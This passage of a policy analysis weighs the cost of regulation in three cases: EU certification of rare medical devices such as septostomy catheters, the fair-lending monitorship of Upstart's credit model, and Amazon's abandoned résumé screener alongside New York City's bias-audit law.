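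Doctors have decades of experience with endovascular atrial septostomy. Evidence on its safety and efficacy appears adequate to support its use, according to *Endovascular atrial septostomy*, guidance from NICE, the body that advises England's health service.

Three companies, Edwards, Medtronic and NuMED, used to supply the catheters. Edwards recalled its versions because the balloons could fail to deflate properly, break up or come off, according to the University of Utah's *Recall* (2019). Medtronic began its recall in August 2020, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Rashkind Balloon Septostomy Catheter* (2020). Both recalls came before the MDR applied, so the regulation did not cause them. As far as Melvin and colleagues knew, the NuMED catheter was the only one left in Europe by 2022.

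NuMED gave them its costs for regulatory assessment:

| Market | Cost | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €135,844 every five years | 18 to 24 months |
| United States | €3,030 once | 30 days |
| Canada | €7,412 once, then €283 a year | Within 47 days |

The European charge is about 45 times the American one, but the two are for different work. The American figure is a small-business fee for a short review of changes to a device the FDA has already cleared, and taxpayers cover part of the agency's costs. The European charge is for the catheter's first assessment under the new law, by a notified body that has to recover its costs from its customers.

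The amount the European charge adds to the price depends on sales. The EU has about 3.6 million births a year, so a rate of one case in 3,000 would mean 1,200 affected babies a year. Some of them would not need the procedure, but some babies with other heart defects would. The table below spreads three costs over five years of sales. The middle one, €250,000, is a rough estimate of the full cost over the five years, combining the median €100,000 for a product certificate with €30,000 a year to maintain it.

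| Catheters sold per year | €135,844 assessment | €250,000 full burden | €3,030 American fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | €23 | €42 | €0.51 |
| 400 | €68 | €125 | €1.52 |
| 100 | €272 | €500 | €6.06 |
| 20 | €1,358 | €2,500 | €30.30 |

If one company served all 1,200 babies, even the full cost of certification would add only €42 to each catheter. Hospitals would surely pay that, because the alternatives include emergency open-heart surgery and an external machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. That cost alone doesn't explain why the last supplier would leave, unless it sold far fewer catheters.

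If three companies shared the market equally, each would have to add €125. The fixed cost therefore favors a single supplier, but if that supplier has to recall its product, hospitals have no replacement. When Edwards and Medtronic left the market, certification became more affordable for NuMED and patients became more dependent on the company.

Delay was a greater danger to this catheter than the fee. NuMED's old certificate was due to expire in July 2023, and a review lasting up to two years could have kept the catheter off the European market for at least a year. NuMED could recover the fee by raising the price, but only if it could still sell the catheter.

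The bottom rows of the table are more typical of devices for rarer defects or unusually small patients. If a company earned €300 on each device before certification costs, it would need to sell about 167 a year to cover €250,000 of those costs over five years. A company that sold 20 a year would lose money even if its device was excellent and every hospital that needed one bought it.

### Devices that doctors use for another purpose

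Pediatric cardiologists often depend on devices designed for adults. Marc Gewillig, a pediatric cardiologist in Leuven who co-wrote the paper with Melvin, reports in a presentation that doctors in his field use devices outside their approved purpose in 63 percent of patients and 99 percent of stent implantations. Gewillig (2024) lists narrowed aortas as one of the few approved uses.

Cook Medical's Formula 414 was a stent for the arteries of the kidney, but doctors also used it to widen the aorta in newborns. Cook stopped selling it in Europe around 2021. A manufacturer may not know about this kind of use, and it has no approval to market the device for it. It may decide that sales don't justify the cost of certification and drop a product that a few hospitals cannot easily replace. Melvin and colleagues present the stent as an example of this risk, but they don't show that Cook withdrew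 it because of the cost of certification.

The evidence is more direct for a balloon and catheter made by the company Balt. Surgeons used them to block the windpipe of a fetus with a hole in its diaphragm, which encourages the lungs to grow. Russo, Benachi and colleagues (2025) report in *The Fall Out of the 2017 European Medical Device Regulation* that Balt stopped distributing the devices in Europe because they had to be recertified. This account comes from specialists who wanted to keep using the devices.

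In a June 2023 open letter, ERKNet, a European network for rare kidney diseases, stated that manufacturers were withdrawing devices with small sales from the EU while continuing to sell them elsewhere (ERKNet, 2023). This suggests that the reason was the extra cost in Europe rather than poor performance. The letter is also useful evidence because doctors have less financial interest in the rules than manufacturers do, though they want as many treatments available as possible.

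### More time, softer evidence rules and a proposed reform

In March 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk devices, provided that their makers have applied for new certificates and meet other conditions. The extension removed the immediate threat to products such as the NuMED catheter, but it also postponed many decisions about whether to certify at all, so the number of withdrawals could still rise sharply. In the Austrian institute's survey, 38 percent of manufacturers had certified no more than a tenth of the products they meant to keep.

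National authorities can also allow a device without a certificate when patients need it. They have done so about 750 times under the MDR, often with several countries granting permission for the same device. The EU-wide version of this procedure would avoid the repetition, but officials have used it only once.

In June 2024 a committee of national regulators and the Commission issued guidance on orphan devices, or devices for rare conditions. The condition must affect no more than 12,000 people in the EU each year, and the device must either fill a gap in treatment or offer an expected benefit over the alternatives. Makers can have such devices certified with limited clinical data if they justify the gaps and collect more data after sale.

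The guidance reduces the cost of evidence but not the notified body's fees. Its definition also covers products with very different finances. Spread over five years, the €250,000 burden comes to about €4 per patient for a device sold to 12,000 patients a year, but €2,500 per patient for one sold to 20.

The Commission proposed a broader reform in December 2025. It would end the fixed five-year renewal, lower the risk class of some devices, create a route for breakthrough devices and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Manufacturers would still have to show that their products meet the same basic safety and performance requirements, according to *Impact on MDR & IVDR Technical Documentation*, an analysis by NAMSA, a research contractor for device companies. The Commission estimates savings of €3.3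 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). That is about 2 percent of annual sales in the European device market.

Ending the fixed renewal would help devices with low sales most. If one payment of €135,844 covered ten years instead of five, the cost per unit for a device selling 100 units a year would fall from €272 to €136. The saving would be smaller if notified bodies charged for any checks that replaced the renewal.

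The reform is not yet law. In June 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, welcomed its aims but needed more work to settle a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The European Parliament's public health committee has approved an amended version that keeps most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). On November 25, 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text.

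A smaller change came sooner. In May 2026 the Commission adopted a separate regulation to make notified bodies' work more predictable and consistent, which the industry welcomed, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

### Unsafe devices and good ones

One argument for the stricter rules is that the old ones failed patients. Women with PIP implants and people with failing metal hips had devices with valid CE marks. The Commission reports no comparable crisis since it introduced the MDR, and national authorities now test more than eight times as many product samples. But most devices in use still have certificates from the old system, and PIP's fraud went on for years before anyone exposed it. The Commission has no estimate of how many injuries the MDR has prevented.

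The balloon catheters offer some support for checking old products again. Edwards and Medtronic both had to recall established devices used in a procedure that doctors trusted. A device "long considered safe", as Russo and colleagues describe the fetal balloon, may have an unnoticed fault. However, problems with catheters already on sale prompted the recalls, not an application for a new certificate, so they support the MDR's closer monitoring after sale more than its requirement that every manufacturer apply again.

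The European Commission accepts in its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) that compliance costs are "disproportionate and unevenly distributed" and fall hardest on small companies and makers of niche devices. The same €250,000 burden adds €500 to a device that sells 100 units a year but €5 to a hip implant that sells 10,000. A faulty hip also stays in the body for years, whereas a septostomy catheter is there for minutes. The strictest proof therefore costs least per patient where it is most valuable, and the EU could reduce the burden on rare devices without weakening its response to the hip scandal.

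Supporters of equal rules can reply that rare devices are harder to monitor. If a device has worked in 100 babies without a fault, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, and when few are sold it may take years to detect the problem. They can also argue that children with rare defects should not have to accept less safety because there are few of them.

That reply is weaker when no other treatment is available, because removing an imperfectly tested device can then expose the child to a riskier operation. Melvin and colleagues therefore want regulators to begin with "last option" products, which have no alternative, and to reduce the cost of keeping them on sale. Someone would first have to compile a list of these products, and Europe still has no complete register of the devices on its market.

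## Upstart and the cost of fairness testing in lending

Certification is a heavy expense for rare devices because it costs the same however few the maker sells. A fairer credit model may instead cost the lender a little on every loan, if it predicts defaults slightly less accurately than the old model. This loss is d, the lost performance in the break-even condition. Companies rarely let outsiders measure it, but Upstart did. Its machine-learning model helps decide who can borrow and at what interest rate. The company earns fees when applicants accept loans from its partner banks, which keep the loans or pass them to investors.

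### What American lenders must do

Two federal laws ban discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all kinds of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other loans tied to a home. The characteristics protected by one or both laws include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, age, disability and family status.

A lender may not use race as a model input, or a close proxy for race, meaning an input that predicts default only or mainly because it correlates with race. Lawyers call both practices disparate treatment. A lender must also tell rejected applicants the main specific reasons for the refusal. A low score is not a specific enough reason, so a lender with a complex model needs a way to work out which inputs lowered an applicant's score.

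A model that meets these requirements can still have a disparate impact, which means that it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even though nobody intended it to. The federal rules that implement ECOA applied this idea to all kinds of credit until July 2026, although the main regulator had stopped enforcing it by that spring. A claim has three steps, which Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) sets out as questions:

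1. Does the model cause a disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does the model serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that still serves that need?

In court, the people suing have to prove the harm and show that a better alternative exists, while the lender has to prove the business need.

### An example with two models

The usual measure of harm is the impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the most favored group's. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, used a stricter threshold of 0.90 when it tested Upstart's model.

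Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 8,000 are white and 2,000 are Black. Its engineers find an alternative model that approves everyone the current one does, plus 120 more Black applicants.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,800 (60%) |
| Black applicants approved | 960 (48%) | 1,080 (54%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 288 (5.0%) | 300 (5.1%) |

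The alternative raises the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.90 and the default rate by 0.1 percentage points. Of the 120 extra borrowers, 108 repay and 12 default. If a repaid loan earns $700 and a default loses $5,000, the lender makes $15,600 more with the alternative. If a default loses $7,000, it makes $8,400 less. Either way, the difference is less than 1 percent of its profit.

Whether the lender must switch depends on how a court reads the third question. The lender can keep its current model if the alternative has to be exactly as accurate, but probably has to switch if the alternative only has to be about as good.

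### The letter that Upstart gave up

Upstart began lending in 2014 with a model that considered applicants' education as well as their credit history. It hoped to approve more people with short credit records, but it risked a discrimination claim because colleges differ in racial makeup. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, issued its first no-action letter, a promise not to take action against a company over specified matters, to Upstart (Consumer Finance Monitor's *no action letter*). The letter was to expire after three years, and Upstart had to send the bureau regular data on its lending and compliance (PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*).

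According to results the CFPB published in 2019, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a more traditional model, and approved borrowers' interest rates were 16 percent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. These are the company's own figures, and they compare two models rather than two groups of real borrowers. Still, investors, who can see whether borrowers repay, kept buying the loans. In 2021 banks made 1.3 million loans through Upstart, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB.

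The bureau renewed the letter for 36 months on November 30, 2020. Under the new terms, Upstart had to notify the bureau before making any significant change to its model. On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add a large number of new variables, and the bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would have ended it on May 30. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that the bureau treated the application as a request to terminate the letter. The bureau terminated it in June, in an order that also addressed the risk that the public could misconstrue what the letter had meant.

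Upstart said it asked to end its no-action letter because it had to keep its models accurate and up to date while the economy was changing significantly (Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022)). Inflation and interest rates were rising quickly in spring 2022, so a model trained on earlier borrowers could soon be inaccurate for new ones.

The letter had lowered Upstart's expected liability, h, in return for a higher cost per update, k. When speed became more valuable, Upstart gave up that protection, accepted the risk of being sued, and kept its product. A maker of medical software could not do the same, because selling an unapproved version is illegal. Upstart's case is evidence that prior review slows updates, but not that it drives lenders out of business. Only eight weeks passed between the notice and the order, too few to tell how long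 a full review would have taken.

### What the monitor tested

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders who use education data could charge graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar graduates of other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but on December 1, 2020, one day after the CFPB renewed its letter, the company agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to a separate review, which no regulator had ordered. Under the agreement, Relman Colfax and two data-analysis firms would examine Upstart's model and publish what they found.

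Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10 percent more than the average for these colleges, the model treats it like any other college whose graduates earn 10 percent above average.

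The monitor looked for close proxies and found no strong evidence of any. Some inputs were good at predicting whether an applicant was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be the main reason they predicted repayment. Upstart agreed to limit such inputs further. A common way to do this is to treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old, so that the model can't tell a 50-year-old's credit history from a 75-year-old's. The test examined inputs individually and could have missed proxies that the model formed by combining them.

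The approval impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021, in a later 2021 sample and again in early 2022, though the monitor did not publish the exact figures. Women's ratio was below 1 but above 0.90, and differences in interest rates were too small to trigger further review. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) notes that the same happens with many credit models, and that a low ratio alone does not prove a violation. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

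### Two fairer models and who would pay for them

The monitor then searched for less discriminatory alternatives. It tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the model's hyperparameters to limit the accuracy lost in making the model less discriminatory. It measured accuracy by Upstart's confidential error score, which combines mistakes about default and early repayment. Early repayment deprives investors of interest.

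Most candidates were too inaccurate or no fairer, but the monitor examined two closely. The table compares each with Upstart's existing model.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

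Upstart would have earned more from either model because it collects a fee on each accepted loan. The banks and investors would have borne the loss, but Upstart would also have suffered if they had taken their money elsewhere.

The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic. The monitor calculated them by assuming that the existing model's predictions were correct, so any disagreement from an alternative model counted as an error. The estimates also leave out rejected applicants who would have repaid, because Upstart has repayment records only for people it approved. The monitor did find that the existing model predicted more defaults than occurred.

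When the monitor tested only how well the models predicted default, Model 2 performed essentially the same as the existing model. Its extra error therefore probably came from its predictions of early repayment. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who would have repaid, but it also missed more people who defaulted.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the recommendation would no longer have applied. This was the second time in 2022 that Upstart's updates had outpaced a review. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to the search method, which tests one combination of variables after another. This is slow and ignores other sources of bias, such as the choice of what the model should predict. The monitor had ruled out faster techniques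 that use race to adjust the model because they could be illegal. Safeguards for Upstart's confidential data also made the work slower than an internal test would have been.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's recommendations, but not the one about accuracy. Both agreed that an alternative model had to serve the business need as well as the existing one did, but they disagreed about how to judge that.

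The monitor based its standard on the uncertainty in measuring a model's accuracy. Upstart tests its models by dividing past loans into equal parts, training on all but one, and testing on the part left out. The error score varies with the part left out. With five parts, the average score had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that about two-thirds of repeated tests would give an average within 10 points of the reported one. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it launched the model, so an alternative that scored within that range was accurate enough. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

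Upstart compared the two models test by test, which can reveal a small but consistent difference. Similarly, if two students sit the same 15 exams, their marks rise and fall together because some exams are harder than others. If one student always scores a point lower, the difference is real even though it is much smaller than the variation between exams. Upstart would count an alternative model as viable only if such a comparison did not show it to be worse.

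The invented lender's measured default rate of 5.0 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the alternative's 5.1 percent is well within the monitor's range. If the lender had 100 times as many loans, the standard error would fall to 0.03 points and the same alternative would fall outside the range, although its cost per loan would be unchanged. A lender's obligation to Black applicants should not shrink because it has more data. The monitor's range for Upstart shows the same effect, shrinking from 10 points to about 5 when the monitor uses 15 test results instead of five, and Model 2 then only just qualifies.

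Upstart's method is better at detecting a difference but does not establish whether anyone would notice it. The monitor trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error score was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five parts of the data. The test had flaws, and in particular the monitor used later data to choose the fairer model's variables. Even so, it suggests that a small difference measured during development may mostly disappear in use.

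The monitor warned that a lender that rejects any measurable loss in performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because engineers built the existing one to do as well as possible on the chosen score. Upstart replied that its business depends on accuracy more than a bank's does, since it has to attract other people's money. It also said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify.

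Some lenders avoid the dispute by setting a tolerance in advance, such as a 5 percent drop in a standard accuracy measure. Relman Colfax reports that they may use the same limit to decide when an aging model needs rebuilding. A lender that does this can't call a loss of accuracy unacceptable in a fairer model while ignoring the same loss in an old one. No court had settled the question when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

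By then Upstart was testing for disparities before every update and searching for alternatives whenever the impact ratio fell below 0.90. It had also developed a search method in which a second model detects disparities and feeds back corrections. But it planned to use this method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs. The cost of tuning thus limited how far the company would go, although it continued lending.

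### Why measures of fairness conflict

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a risk score can meet three reasonable requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of bad outcomes. The requirements are that a given score means the same risk in every group, that people who turn out to be good risks have the same average score in every group, and that the same holds for people who turn out to be bad risks.

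Alexandra Chouldechova derived a related result, published in 2017, that is easy to check by hand. Let p be the share of a group that would default, v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and c the share of defaulters the model catches. The share of good borrowers the model wrongly refuses must then be

p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Suppose that 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would default. In both groups, the model refuses 60 percent of those who would default, and half of those it refuses would have defaulted.

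| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Refused | 120 | 240 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Approved | 88% | 76% |

The model is equally reliable in both groups, but a borrower in group B who would repay is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in the other group. The impact ratio is 0.86, below the monitor's threshold. If the lender equalized the rates of wrongful refusal without changing v, it could catch only about 27 percent of group B's defaulters, and there would be 67 more defaults per 1,000 applicants.

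These results explain why someone can always find a measure by which a lender's model looks unfair. The conflict shrinks as predictions improve or default rates converge, and the results do not show how large it is in practice. The groups' default rates are not fixed either. People who had to borrow at higher interest rates in the past are more likely to have defaulted, partly because their payments were larger.

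### Evidence that the cost can be small

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani measured the conflict between fairness and accuracy in public programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each program could help only a limited number of people and used a model to choose them. When the researchers adjusted the selection to include a similar share of the people in need from each group, the loss of accuracy was negligible.

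Lenders can't simply copy this method, because it sets a different cutoff for each group, and an American lender that did so by race would be committing disparate treatment. To search legally for a fairer model, a lender can use race only to measure the results of models that don't include it, which leaves fewer ways to narrow the gap.

Later research has concentrated on the search for less discriminatory models. In 2024 Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun published a method that either finds one with the required performance or proves that none exists. They applied it to consumer finance data and found that ordinary models can discriminate more than their performance requires. The proof covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and are far simpler than Upstart's, but it would give a small lender definite evidence to show a court.

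Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Hall warned in 2024 that a lender who tries thousands of models and keeps the fairest may have picked one that was fair on that sample only by luck. The monitor's requirement that improvements be statistically significant reduces this risk, but a lender would still need to check the chosen model on new applicants. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas concluded that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory alternative is adequate and that somebody has to judge what is reasonable, a question on which Upstart and its monitor failed to agree.

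Large sellers can afford searching, like certification, more easily than small ones can. Upstart's partner banks share one model, so they can also share the cost of testing it.

### Asking for fairness without choosing a kind

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue in *Fair-Enough AI* that regulators create much of the cost themselves. They say governments list goals such as accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them. Officials then criticize a product for failing at one goal, even if any improvement there would make the product worse at another. They call this combination "abdication" and "ad-hoc criticism", and predict that companies will either treat the rules as paperwork or develop products slowly for fear of criticism they cannot foresee.

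Bambauer and Zarsky discuss the study of colleges that led to the Upstart monitorship, a study the White House cited in its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It compared three fictional borrowers who differed only in whether they had studied at Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University (NYU). The Howard graduate was offered a worse price than the NYU graduate. But the colleges also differ in admission scores and graduates' earnings. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the charge of racial bias would still hold if Howard graduates paid the same as graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white college with similar career prospects. They also ask how much extra interest it would be fair to charge everyone else if the lender had to ignore colleges.

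They propose that, where the law sets no clear priority, an algorithm should count as "fair enough" if its developer made the trade-offs deliberately and carefully. This would make costs far more predictable.

One reply is that American lending law did choose a kind of fairness. The disparate impact test compared outcomes by group, and the lender's business need limited how much it had to do to reduce disparities. Upstart and the monitor agreed on this measure, on the 0.90 threshold for starting a search for a less discriminatory model, and on nearly everything else. They had no official guidance on how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. This supports a narrower point than the one Bambauer and Zarsky make, and a regulator could have fixed the problem by publishing an acceptable loss of accuracy.

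Their standard also accepts any careful choice, so it gives no protection to applicants whose interests the developer weighed and rejected. Upstart considered its trade-off very carefully and settled on a rule that, in the monitor's view, might almost never lead to a fairer model. The standard works best where several kinds of fairness conflict and the affected groups disagree about which matters most. It is less persuasive where a model such as Model 2 would benefit many applicants at a small cost to investors.

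### Federal withdrawal and state enforcement

The CFPB has since dropped the requirement behind most of this testing. In April 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, and a year later the bureau issued a rule under which ECOA no longer covers it. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026)). It had already told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact when supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including through proxies, and must give reasons for refusing credit.

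The bureau justifies the rule by arguing that the statute's wording does not support claims based on effects alone. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modeled ECOA on a job discrimination law under which the Supreme Court had already accepted such claims, and that regulators of both parties had for about 50 years read ECOA as allowing them. The center's lawyers represent plaintiffs in one of the two lawsuits against the rule.

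The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the earlier suit in Washington, with Relman Colfax among its lawyers. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organizations filed theirs in Boston on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they could strike down the rule. An applicant in an ordinary discrimination case could also ask the court to reject the bureau's interpretation.

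Mortgage lenders gain less from the change than Upstart does. Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its own rules on them. For personal and car loans, which make up much of Upstart's business, such claims may now have to be brought under state law.

Some states have kept enforcing disparate-impact law. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to set up a testing and oversight program, and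 no court ruled on the allegations. The college variable raises the same concern as Upstart's education data, but Upstart had been testing its model for years. A $2.5 million penalty is not severe for a large lender, so the threat of action by many states and the damage to a lender's reputation probably matter more than any single settlement.

A national lender therefore can't safely stop testing, but it now faces rules that vary by state. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block a new disparate impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Relman Colfax tried to avoid that problem by searching only among models that didn't use race. Lenders could still argue that choosing among those models by their effect on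 Black applicants is a choice based on race. If a court agreed, searching for less discriminatory alternatives would itself become a legal risk, and a lender in New Jersey could face a claim whether it searched or not.

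## Amazon's hiring tool and New York City's bias audits

Upstart kept lending while it argued with its monitor over how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Amazon abandoned its tool for screening job applicants, and people often cite it as a working system that a company dropped because nobody could guarantee its fairness. New York City later passed a law that requires much less than a guarantee. Employers who use such a tool must have an outside auditor compare its results by race and sex every year, but they may keep using it whatever the auditor finds.

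### Ten years of résumés

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs to read résumés and give each applicant one to five stars. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report, made the project public, relying on five unnamed people familiar with it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years. Each model learned to recognize about 50,000 terms.

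Most of those résumés came from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the models rated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

A model can learn this even if its training data don't list applicants' sex. Suppose a company had 900 male and 100 female applicants and hired 90 of the men and 5 of the women. A word that appears only on women's résumés would then be associated with a 5 percent chance of being hired, compared with 10 percent for men, so a model trained to predict hiring would give a lower score to résumés containing that word.

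Amazon's engineers edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but they could not rule out that the models would sort people by other clues. Deleting "women's" from a résumé does not remove the name of a sorority or a softball team, and nobody can check every combination of 50,000 terms by hand. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

### Whether the tool ever worked

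According to the same report, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. Amazon has published no trial of the tool. A near-random ranking is useless to a recruiter even if it is fair, so the case does not meet the argument's first requirement, that the technology does its stated job.

The bias and the poor recommendations may have had the same cause. The models gave little weight to skills such as writing code, because most applicants for technical jobs listed them, and instead distinguished applicants by details such as their choice of verbs. Removing the word "women's" would not have helped the models identify good engineers.

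The tool performed so poorly that Amazon would have had little reason to keep it even if it had cared nothing about fairness. The lack of a guarantee may also have helped to persuade executives to drop it. No regulator had ordered Amazon to stop. Its recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied solely on them, and Amazon told Reuters that they had never used it to evaluate candidates. The company kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one of the five people said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, with a focus on diversity.

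### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a compilation of the law with its regulations and official answers to questions, sets out what an employer has to do:

1. Decide whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion.
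2. Hire an independent auditor to carry out a bias audit no more than a year before using the tool, and repeat it every year.
3. Publish a summary of the results in the employment section of its website.
4. Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They may ask for another way to be assessed, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The regulations interpret the first step narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Amazon's recruiters looked at the star ratings alongside other information, so the company could plausibly have decided that the law did not apply.

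The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe as much as $546,500, plus further fines for failing to notify candidates.

### What an audit costs

Auditors do not seem to publish standard prices for bias audits, so any figure is a guess. The required arithmetic is only counting the applicants and successes in each group and dividing, and software can do much of it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a program that the audit firm Eticas built for this purpose. The paper lists data requirements and data reliability among the difficulties, so collecting good records may be more work than analyzing them.

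A $20,000 audit would cost $2 per applicant for an employer with 10,000 applicants a year and $100 per applicant for one with 200. The city allows a vendor to commission an audit of its own tool, and employers can rely on a shared audit under certain conditions. Small employers can therefore avoid much of the disadvantage that makers of rare medical devices face.

An employer that compared only the fee and the fines would skip a $20,000 audit if it thought its chance of paying the maximum fine for a full year was less than about 1 in 27. It might also consider that publishing a bad result gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, which can raise its expected liability by far more than the audit fee.

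### What an audit can show

The auditor reports impact ratios, the measure that Upstart's monitor used for loan approvals. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80. A ratio below 0.80 breaches federal employment regulators' four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with it, though the employer might well be breaking federal law.

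The true ratio can differ from the reported one when some applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose another 40 people applied to the employer in the example without stating their sex, and 12 of them advanced. The reported ratio would still be 0.80. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.74, and if all were men, it would be 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule.

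For tools that score applicants, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. Recruiters rarely interview half of all applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the recruiter interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticize the audits for using measures that do not reflect how employers use the tools.

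The audit also does not measure whether a tool finds good employees. A program that picked names at random would treat men and women alike and, with enough applicants, would score close to 1.00. With only 100 men and 100 women, each with a 50 percent chance of selection, its score would fall below 0.80 about one time in nine. The law covers only race and sex, so an audit would not detect a tool that rejected older or disabled applicants.

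### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3 percent).

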